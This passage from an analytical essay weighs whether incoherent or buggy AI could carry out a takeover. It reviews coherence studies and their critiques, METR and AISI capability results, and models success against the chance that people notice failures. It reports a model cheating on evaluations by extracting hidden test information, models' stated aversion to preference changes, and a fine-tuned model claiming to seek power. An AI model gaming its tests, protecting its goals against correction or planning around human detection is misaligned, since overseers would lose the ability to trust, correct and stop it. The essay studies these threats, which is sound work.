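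The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the reassuring conclusion wouldn't follow even if the survey were right. He rewrote the argument with amoebas in the place of humans and humans in the place of AI. Amoebas are simpler and more consistent than people, yet people kill them whenever they pour bleach down a drain. Incoherence would be reassuring only if we knew that it grows fast enough with intelligence to cancel out the growth in power. Sohl-Dickstein had raised this possibility himself, and suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. By that formula, a system that applies 30% of its 100 units of capability to its goal is much less coherent than one that applies 80% of its 10 units, but nearly four times as effective.

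Gwern's amoebas are a better example of harm than of takeover, because people don't pour bleach on amoebas to gain control over them. Cattle are a closer comparison, because humans control them completely even though farmers, shoppers and governments want incompatible things.

Another commenter on the 2023 post, who was planning for AI systems about as incoherent as humans, at least at first, rejected its premise that most work on AI risk expects machines to be more coherent than people. Very incoherent systems would struggle to take over the world, but they would also struggle to find customers, so developers who select for useful systems will select for coherence along with intelligence. The post's premise fits Omohundro's argument much better than MIRI's 2025 version, which doesn't require perfectly consistent preferences.

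### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* measures coherence instead of relying on opinions about it. It uses a standard statistical formula in which error equals bias squared plus variance. For example, a person who weighs 70 kg might own two bathroom scales. The blue scale always shows 73, which is 3 kg too high, so its bias squared is 9 and its variance is zero. The red scale shows 67 half the time and 73 the other half. Its average is correct, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9, which gives it the same total error as the blue scale.

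Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0% for the blue scale and 100% for the red one. They associate errors like the blue scale's with an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and errors like the red scale's with the hot mess.

To apply this to AI, the researchers gave each model the same task at least 30 times and recorded how the outcomes varied. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly available models of different sizes. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench (repairing real software, with unit tests to check each repair). They also asked the models about safety matters, such as whether they would mind being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured error as a distance between probability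 distributions instead of a squared difference, and they found similar patterns with other measures.

On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about harder questions, so this could mean that they guess when a question is too hard for them. To check, the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. Using the maker's settings to have a model think for longer reduced error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

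Hägele and colleagues call the link between length and inconsistency their most robust finding, and it is also the most relevant to takeover, which would presumably take a very long series of actions. They point out that small deviations tend to add up over such a series unless something corrects them.

The results for model size are much less clear. The researchers tested Qwen3 models on MMLU and ranked the questions' difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as the models got bigger. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, and the researchers describe the rise as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also showed a rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't.

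The researchers got a clearer trend from an artificial task. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in steps of fixed length. Each network then had to descend on its own, starting each step where its previous one had ended. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and bias shrank much faster with size than variance did. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

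*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the smaller networks missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different goal. This objection seems right. The training examples all led to the same kind of place, so a network had no other objective to learn. The "Hot Mess" paper's interpretation requires the bias in this experiment to measure a flaw in the networks' goals, but it measures a flaw in their capability.

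The researchers also found that averaging many attempts reduces variance. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging 16 answers, for example, cut the variance to roughly a sixteenth and left the bias unchanged. An agent can't average actions it can't undo, like sending an email, but it could presumably draft several emails and compare them before sending one.

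Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

### How errors can shrink while error-incoherence grows

Critics object mainly that error-incoherence is a proportion, which can rise while everything it is made of gets smaller. Suppose Model A has a bias squared of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and Model B has 0.01 and 0.04:

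| | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Model A, averaging ten attempts | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 3% |

Model B counts as far more incoherent, although its error is an eighth as large and its behaviour varies less than half as much. Anyone who wanted a reliable assistant would choose B, including someone who wanted help with a crime. The same measure rates a rock as perfectly coherent, because its behaviour never varies. The LessWrong critic describes an extreme case in which a model's variance is tiny and its bias is a thousand times smaller still. Almost all of that model's error is variance, but it would be strange to feel safe because of that.

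The critic also complains that the abstract and the publicity focused on exceptions, when coherence stayed level or improved with model size in most of the experiments. The paper largely leaves out the case of a deceptive system, which would give friendly answers with a few random slips while it was being tested.

One of the paper's authors replied and accepted part of this. The author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. They had studied only whether a model's errors agree across separate attempts, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper and blog post replace "incoherence" with "error-incoherence", but the new abstract still includes the prediction that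 AI systems are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal".

A commenter under the critique defended that prediction better than the paper does. If a model becomes very good at achieving goals before it learns which goals it ought to have, its unwanted actions should be consistent, because it would be pursuing the wrong goal effectively. A model that picked a new goal each day would keep undoing its own work, so it would not be very capable. Random failures would therefore count against the picture of a capable system with the wrong goal. The commenter regarded the evidence as extremely weak, which seems about right. In most of the experiments the model was trying to answer a question correctly, and a wrong answer, such as the name of the wrong enzyme, isn't evidence of any goal. Another commenter pointed out that varied behaviour can be part of a good strategy. A poker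 player who bluffs at random intervals is harder to beat than one who never bluffs, but would be scored as less consistent.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a vanishingly small share of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to optimising one fixed objective. The LessWrong critic's reply, written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, is that the same is true of producing grammatical English. Training doesn't pick a system at random, and developers are working hard to build systems that stay on track through long tasks.

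In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues raised a more technical objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, which re-analysed the data behind the claim about model size. Each attempt in those experiments produced a single letter. With single-letter answers, if the model's most common answer is right, the formula counts practically all of its error as variance, however rare the mistakes are. When they ran made-up results through the original code, a model that answered correctly eight times out of nine scored 100% for incoherence, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 12.5%.

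Over a whole set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. For example, suppose a weak model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time to five of them, and answers each of the other five correctly eight times out of ten. Ten of its 100 answers are unusual and 60 are wrong, so it scores about 17%. A stronger model gets five questions right every time and each of the other five right nine times out of ten. Five of its answers are unusual, half as many as the weak model's, but those five are also its only wrong answers, so it scores 100%.

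Graham and colleagues then tried four more ordinary measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right. On both GPQA and the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This largely refutes the idea that bigger language models give less consistent answers. The finding about longer reasoning isn't affected, because they didn't re-measure it and it also appeared on the software repairs, which weren't multiple choice.

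Perhaps the most important reservation about the hot mess view comes from Hägele and colleagues, who proposed it. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and the objective it was trained on, and the gap between that objective and what its makers really wanted, known as misspecification. They expect variance and the first gap to shrink towards zero as models improve, but greater capability does nothing to close the second. Similarly, if a factory adjusts its bathroom scales against a standard weight that is 2 kg out, then the better it gets at its job, the closer every scale comes to being wrong by exactly 2 kg. The experiments could hardly have detected this effect, because the researchers chose tasks with clear right answers and believed that misspecification played no real part in them. They do worry that misspecification would come to account for most of the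 error where the training objective is poor. A very capable system would then fail consistently, as in the classic takeover argument.

### Stated preferences that fit into a ranking

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability concerns preferences rather than errors. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's preferences were consistent with each other. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked each model to reply "A" or "B" for the state of the world it would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, in case the order affected the answer.

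They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single scale. Each outcome has a range of positions on the scale, described by a bell curve. The model should choose the higher of two outcomes more reliably when their curves are further apart or narrower. For example, if both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 1 apart, the model should choose the higher outcome about 76% of the time. The better the scale predicts choices that the researchers left out when fitting it, the more the model resembles an agent with a utility function.

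The fitted utility scales predicted models' choices better as the models got larger, and circular preferences became rarer. A model that answered by tossing coins would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models had them in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as an expected-utility maximiser would. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

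Some of the models' preferences were alarming, but others were not. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, which resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't mean present models actively resist such changes. But larger models were also more averse to outcomes that would give them coercive power, which one would not expect of a system inclined to seize power.

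One of their results doesn't fit the general picture well, because larger models resembled an ideal agent less closely in how they discounted future money. The larger the model, the more closely its discounting followed a hyperbolic curve, as human discounting does. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 when day 30 comes. Mazeika and colleagues stress that such a curve leaves a lot of weight on the distant future, but it is also a standard example of discounting that leads people to abandon their earlier plans.

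Later researchers mostly accept that the pattern in the answers is real. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted scales predicted about 94% of the choices that weren't used to fit them, and never less than 88.9%. But critics doubt whether the pattern reveals anything that deserves to be called values.

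One reason for doubt is that the comparisons force a choice, so a model with no preference between saving people from two countries still has to name one. Some faint association with the countries' names may determine its answer. Graham and colleagues note that when other researchers added a neutral option to comparisons of this type, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the ranking for inconsistencies in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, with more or less of whatever made it attractive. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. According to Graham and colleagues' summary, models at every level of capability often did not. Thornley's preferential gaps could explain this, because a model that has such a gap but is forced to choose may pick A the first time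 and B the next, even if A has been improved in between. So the ranking may have looked complete partly because the models could not abstain.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's preferences between countries also shift with the context in which people use it. A model's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives looks much less like a settled value if it may change when the model is used for a different task.

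The most damaging criticism for the takeover argument is that this evidence consists of what models say they prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses economists' distinction between stated preferences, found by asking, and revealed preferences, inferred from choices. It cites another study that examined revealed preferences directly and found them only moderately coherent. Zhou and Ackerman tried using the fitted preferences as incentives, expecting a model to work harder for an outcome it ranks highly, but found no reliable effect. If an agent can rank 500 states of the world but makes no extra effort to bring about the ones at the top, its rankings are opinions rather than goals.

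The same models will work for a long time at a task that someone gives them, so it would be rash to conclude that they have no goals that affect their behaviour. They may be much more consistent about the goals in their instructions than about the preferences they state in a questionnaire. Premise 2 of the takeover argument requires AI to pursue a goal in its actions, not to state consistent preferences.

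### The same question, twenty times

Graham and colleagues also ran a new test, designed to give a model no good reason to contradict itself. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that either have high stakes or have an obviously desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, or what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. They asked each question 20 times, and the model could reason first and could answer that it had no preference. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together.

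The effective number of positions is 1 if all of a model's answers to a question are compatible and 2 if they divide evenly between two incompatible views. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including some of the latest, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of the questions produced a single position in all 20 attempts.

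This result should reassure anyone who wants dependable software, and it is some evidence against the view that language models are too muddled to hold any position. But Graham and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. They designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. Many of the questions also have answers that developers train into their models. And a model that holds the same view in 20 short conversations may not stick to one plan through a week of work.

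Graham and colleagues got a very different result from models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. Safety researchers often give an ordinary model extra training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and study the resulting "model organism", much as doctors study a disease in mice. The one tested here had learned to write insecure code without mentioning that it was insecure, which earlier work had found to cause much broader misbehaviour. When asked 20 times who it was, this model gave five incompatible accounts of itself, while the ordinary model it came from gave the same account each time. When asked whether it had any goals that its developers hadn't intended, the model trained on insecure code claimed in one answer to strive for maximum power and in another to want to make the world a better place.

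An answer like the one about maximum power is much weaker evidence of a power-seeking agent when the model contradicts it on the next attempt. But this inconsistency may result from the narrowness of the extra training, so it doesn't show that badly trained systems will always be too disorganised to be dangerous. Some of the models given this training, including the one that wrote insecure code, also became worse at school mathematics, so a general loss of ability may explain part of their inconsistency. Others contradicted themselves without any such loss. Two of these had learned to slant their answers about economics to the left or the right, and when the researchers mixed an equal amount of harmless material into the training, the contradictions fell to the level of the ordinary model. The researchers ran only a few trials of this kind. Still, companies train their models on an enormous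 range of material, so a goal flaw that developed during ordinary training might well leave the model as consistent as before.

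## Whether bugs would make a takeover fail

An AI could pursue one goal steadily and still fail to take over because it misjudged what would work. The objection from bugs is therefore about the AI's competence, which the classic argument assumes in premises 1 and 6. A computational physicist who writes as titotal has defended this objection at length, arguing that almost any AI clever enough to attempt a takeover would be too flawed to complete one.

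### The argument from bugs

titotal argues that because all complex programs have bugs and all humans and animals have mental flaws, we should expect advanced AI to have flaws too, unless somebody gives a very good reason why not. This is hard to dispute, but we can't infer from it how many flaws there will be or where.

The next premise is that developers remove the flaws that hurt a system's performance at the work they are training it for, and mostly leave other flaws alone. Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, and this did not harm his chess. An AI might likewise excel at its job despite being very bad at things nobody tested.

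According to titotal, developers will not debug the skills an AI would need to conquer the world. For example, a company that builds an AI to make paperclips will not debug the AI's grasp of geopolitics.

titotal draws on physics to argue that even a very intelligent system may not be able to work out a whole takeover plan in advance. Solving the Schrödinger equation exactly, to predict how electrons behave, would take more memory than there are atoms in the universe, even for a system of a few atoms. Physicists use approximations instead, and they have to check these by experiment because more computing power doesn't guarantee the accuracy they want. Other problems can't be solved because information is missing. For example, no one, however clever, could reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a log of their chats.

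In one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into a microscopic factory. titotal doubts that anyone could model the proteins accurately enough to do this without a great deal of trial and error, and argues that any plan for world domination would contain steps like this. Trial and error takes time, some trials fail, and people might notice them.

titotal concludes that an AI above one threshold could escape its developers and attack people, but only an AI above a higher threshold could win. titotal expects a great many systems to pass the lower threshold before any passes the higher one, and their failed attacks to serve as warning shots.

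titotal also argues that real AI will not be a "fanatical maximiser", meaning a system that pursues one fixed goal to its extreme. Humans aren't like that, and neither is existing software. Training favours whatever behaviour developers reward, and fanaticism pays off only if the system actually conquers the world. Until then, it has to spend computing power on plotting, and it faces a crisis every time its developers decide to change its goals. A system that aims to make a reasonable number of paperclips in a reasonable time has no use for the whole planet.

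This is a claim about what AI would want, so it could be true even if AI had no bugs. It also weakens the hope for early warning shots, because fewer fanatical AIs would probably mean fewer failed rebellions to learn from. titotal expects some AIs to rebel too soon because they are desperate to protect their goals, but an AI that didn't mind having its goals changed would have no such reason to rush.

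### Fifty steps

Much of the argument's force comes from the way small chances of failure add up over many steps. If a takeover requires 50 steps and the AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of succeeding at all of them is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

But this assumes that one failure at any step ruins the plan, and most failures don't. Someone who gets no answer to an email can send another. A failure is fatal mainly when somebody notices it, understands what it means and stops the plan.

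Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds, and *d* the chance that people notice a failed attempt and stop the plan. If nobody notices, the AI tries again. Each step then ends either in success or in discovery, and the chance that it ends in success is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

The chance of a failure that nobody notices is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). After such a failure, the AI retries the step, so the formula doesn't count it as a possible ending. If *p* is 90% and people notice half of all failures, a step succeeds 94.7% of the time (0.9/0.95), and the whole plan succeeds about 7% of the time. If people notice only a tenth of failures, the plan succeeds about 58% of the time.

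| Share of failures that people notice | Plan succeeds if *p* = 50% | Plan succeeds if *p* = 90% | Plan succeeds if *p* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | practically never | 0.5% | 61% |
| Half | practically never | 7% | 78% |
| One in ten | 0.9% | 58% | 95% |
| One in a hundred | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |

Whether bugs would make a takeover fail depends on how many of the AI's failures people notice. An AI that fails at half of what it tries, when people miss 99% of its failures, does at least as well as one that fails once in a hundred attempts when people miss none. At 90% reliability, an AI that carried the plan through to the end would fail between five and six times on average. If people noticed a tenth of those failures, the AI would have a fair chance of never being caught.

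To conclude that bugs would make a takeover fail, the critic needs to show both that the AI would have bugs and that people would see the results and act on them.

The numbers are invented and the formula is simplified. It overstates the AI's chances by assuming that the AI can retry without penalty and knows when it has failed. But it also understates them by assuming that one noticed failure stops the AI for good, when people might mistake the failure for an ordinary software fault and carry on.

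The most important assumption is that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the research nonprofit tracks what AI agents can do, gives some evidence against this. METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5 several times on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and got mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with that last group.

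Suppose each of the 50 steps has a 2% chance of falling in a blind spot, where the AI fails however often it tries. The plan then has only a 36% chance of avoiding every blind spot, even if nobody is watching. Titotal's argument is strongest here, because a flaw that training never addressed is more likely to be a blind spot than an occasional slip.

However, an AI can choose its plan. titotal gives the example of an AI that has read every manual on backflips but still falls over when it tries one in a robot body. A commenter replied that such an AI would know it was likely to fall, so it would avoid plans that involve backflips or find an innocent-looking way to practise. titotal answered that a takeover would inevitably involve something the AI hadn't practised, since no training data exists for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. They also disagreed about how long an AI could safely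 wait and learn. titotal thinks an AI that waits risks being overtaken by a newer one with different goals.

### Practice, later versions and human error

The premise that nobody will train AI for conquest is true only in a narrow sense. Another commenter listed abilities that would help with a takeover and that people will certainly want AI to have, including strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering, persuasion and running large organisations. Running a multinational company has much more in common with taking control of humanity than playing chess does. This seems right, and training AI in such work would remove many of the blind spots that titotal's argument relies on, though probably not all of them. A company can usually count on courts, suppliers and its own staff to cooperate, but people would change their behaviour once they understood that an AI was attempting a takeover.

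A further objection is that one system is unlikely to be close to the best at all of these things. No human is, because specialists do better. titotal compares this to a relay race in which one excellent triathlete always loses to a team of a champion swimmer, a champion cyclist and a champion runner. On this view, the most capable AI will consist of many specialised programs under a manager program that needn't be very clever, and people could replace a rebellious manager without losing much. The commenter replied that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, so the abilities of general-purpose AI seem to improve together.

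Developers will also keep improving these systems. If bugs make the first version fail, they will fix the ones that make it less useful and release another. Critics of titotal's argument note that AI systems for the board game Go went from beating some good players to beating the best within months. titotal replies that such a system can practise against itself at machine speed, whereas self-driving cars have to cope with rare events on real roads and have taken far longer than expected. A takeover would presumably be more like driving than Go.

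Later versions may arrive sooner than they used to. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI gets from the first of titotal's two thresholds to the second twice as fast, people have half as long to learn from the systems in between. But faster research inside a company doesn't speed up experiments that depend on other people or on slow physical processes.

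The shortest reply is that humans make mistakes too, and this hasn't helped chimpanzees in their conflicts with us. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, for example. But chimpanzees can't recognise a mistake in human planning, let alone exploit it, so *d* is practically zero in their case. People could recognise many of an AI's mistakes, at least at first, and they own the computers it runs on.

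The writer juggins argued in 2025 that even a superintelligent AI will make mistakes, and that these mistakes are an extra danger. Knowing facts about a task is different from being able to do it, and that ability comes mostly from trying and failing. An AI that attempts something radically new will have no record of earlier attempts to learn from, so it will sometimes fail, however intelligent it is. A system capable of dominating humanity could also kill everyone by mishandling physics that only it understood. Its fallibility would not protect people from a deliberate attack for long either, because wiping out humanity would soon be well within its abilities.

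An AI that had never tried to gain control of anything could cause the accident that juggins fears. The accident would be a catastrophe, but its possibility isn't evidence that buggy systems could carry out a takeover. Fallibility can make a takeover less likely while making a fatal accident more likely.

Some of juggins's readers doubted that the mistakes would continue. One argued that an extremely intelligent system would test its plans in simulations built up from atoms to cells and people. Nobody can run such a simulation exactly, because of the physics that titotal describes, but an approximate one might be good enough for many purposes. Another reader imagined a problem that a person could solve given 1,000 years to think and then 100 different plans to try, only one of which had to work. If each plan has a 5% chance, there is an over 99% chance that at least one works. But if the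 AI tries them one after another, and people notice one failure in ten and stop it, its chance of success falls to about 34%.

### How reliable current systems are over long tasks

METR's measurements are the best-known evidence on how well AI manages long pieces of work. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs an AI agent on them, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human, and the AI usually finishes them much faster.

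Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page on a technology website, gives both figures for six models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
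| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The plausible range for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Still, the 80% horizon is clearly much shorter than the 50% horizon, by a factor of four to ten. METR says that the two horizons have followed very similar trends, so models are becoming more reliable at tasks of any given length, but the ratio between the horizons isn't shrinking. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

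A plan made up of 50 tasks, each of a length at which Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time, would succeed about once in 70,000 tries if the AI couldn't retry any task. If it could keep retrying until people noticed a failure, and they noticed one failure in ten, the plan would succeed 29% of the time. So we can't tell from a time horizon alone whether a long plan is hopeless.

Newer models have made the horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In some tasks, the model extracted information about hidden tests instead of solving the problem. Such cheating is a defect to the testers, but it is hardly a sign of incompetence. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon would be about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs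 out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these measurements robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

There is also evidence that these figures overstate what AI can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations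 from METR's chart predicted. This supports titotal's argument, since a takeover would be extremely messy work.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests that are closer to a step in a takeover. It builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can break into them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs in AISI's first tests and in six of ten in a later round.

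If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, three completions in ten would mean that the model got through each step 96.3% of the time, and six in ten would mean 98.4%. Because the chances of passing each step multiply, a small improvement at each step doubles the chance of finishing, which favours the AI.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed at all. Twelve successes don't prove perfect reliability, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time would still get 12 out of 12 in about one of every 15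 such tests. But the speed of the change is evidence against a long interval between systems that can attempt an attack and systems that can complete it.

How the models succeeded also matters for titotal's argument. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. As titotal would have predicted, they evidently couldn't compute the whole attack in advance, but they succeeded without doing so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Trial and error is a much smaller obstacle on a computer than in work involving proteins or governments.

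The test shows very little about what happens when people notice a failure, because the network had automated protection but no person or AI responding to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and, through a configuration mistake, given them more access than it intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official of the National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. In the formula's terms, AISI measured the models' chance of success with *d* close to zero.

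### Self-improvement with errors

titotal accepts that a self-improving AI could find and remove some of its own bugs, but argues that it could never become perfect this way, because its process of correction is flawed as well. titotal's example is an AI that reasons by updating probabilities but starts out practically certain that the earth is flat. It would come to believe in ever more elaborate conspiracies instead of gradually becoming a good scientist.

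Overconfidence alone wouldn't cause this. Suppose the AI gives odds of a million to one in favour of a flat earth, then sees independent photographs from space, each ten times more likely if the earth is round. After six photographs the odds are even, and after nine they are 1,000 to one in favour of a round earth. But if the AI is convinced that conspirators fake all such photographs, it will consider them equally likely whatever shape the earth is, and no number of them will change its mind.

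A flaw of this type can last indefinitely, but only if it doesn't spoil results that the AI or its makers check. An AI that planned shipping routes from a flat map would get its arrival times badly wrong, and somebody would investigate. The flaws that survive will mostly concern things the AI hasn't yet tried. So titotal is right that self-correction doesn't lead to perfection, but an AI needs correct beliefs only about whatever its plan depends on.

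Errors could also change the AI's goal. Bostrom expected advanced systems to protect their goals, and a takeover by a self-improving AI might seem to require it to copy its goal flawlessly into each new version. If it rewrites itself 20 times and has a 95% chance of preserving its goal each time, the original goal has only a 36% chance of surviving.

That would be a poor result by the original AI's standards, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a takeover. People would still lose control of their future if the AI that took over had a different goal from its first version. The errors would protect people only if they led the new goal to give much more weight to human control than the old one did, and there is no reason to expect random errors to do that. By the same arithmetic, even if developers get the goal right at first, there is a 64% chance that it will have changed by the twentieth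 version.

Imperfect copying could still help people by slowing self-improvement. An AI that protects its goals would avoid building a successor with different ones, if it recognised the danger. One of juggins's readers worried that a clever but unwise system would go ahead anyway and produce a more powerful one that didn't share its goals.

Frequent changes of goal would also disrupt long plans, because later versions of the AI might abandon what earlier ones began. But a goal only has to last as long as the plan does. If an AI typically kept the same goals for ten years and could gain control in one, a change of goals would probably come too late to prevent a takeover.

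## How a system could be competent and still have the wrong goal

A takeover requires an AI with few serious capability flaws and at least one serious goal flaw. Some critics think nobody could build such an AI. They argue that engineers skilled enough to build an unstoppable machine would also be skilled enough to give it the right goal, and that less skilled engineers would build a machine with so many other defects that people could stop it.

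Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gave the best-known version of this dilemma in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that takeover scenarios require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire human brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. Pinker regards balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means as part of intelligence itself, rather than separate features that an engineer might forget to add.

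The dilemma assumes that skill is a single quantity, so anyone skilled enough to build a powerful AI is also skilled enough to give it the right goal. Suppose a hundred projects try to build an extremely powerful AI and ten succeed. Suppose also that every project, whether or not its AI is powerful, has an even chance of getting the goal right. About 95 projects then do nothing terrible, because their AIs are either weak or have the right goal. But about five of the ten powerful AIs have the wrong goal. To rule these out, the critics need to show that projects able to build a powerful AI nearly always get its goal right too.

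Bostrom made a related point in *Superintelligence*. A project can fail in many harmless ways, such as running out of money, and a weak system that malfunctions does limited damage. Only a project that got most things right could build a machine powerful enough to cause the worst failures. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the history of failed software projects that a faulty AI would be harmless. But it gives no reason to think that a project that got most things right would get the goal wrong.

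### A machine that knows its plan is a mistake

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore went further than Pinker and argued that the scenarios contradict themselves. In the title scenario, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, and it decides to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure.

A superintelligent machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Some of its abstract concepts may not correspond to anything definite in the world, its probabilities contain errors, and its conclusions may depend on where it had to cut a long search short. The programmers can therefore tell the machine that the drip is a perfect example of such an error. For the scenario to continue, the machine has to reply that it doesn't care. This reply assumes that once the machine has reached a conclusion, it never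 asks whether its reasoning was sound. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks no intelligent system could tolerate the contradiction between this doctrine and what it knows about itself, and he expects the machine to redesign itself to be safe.

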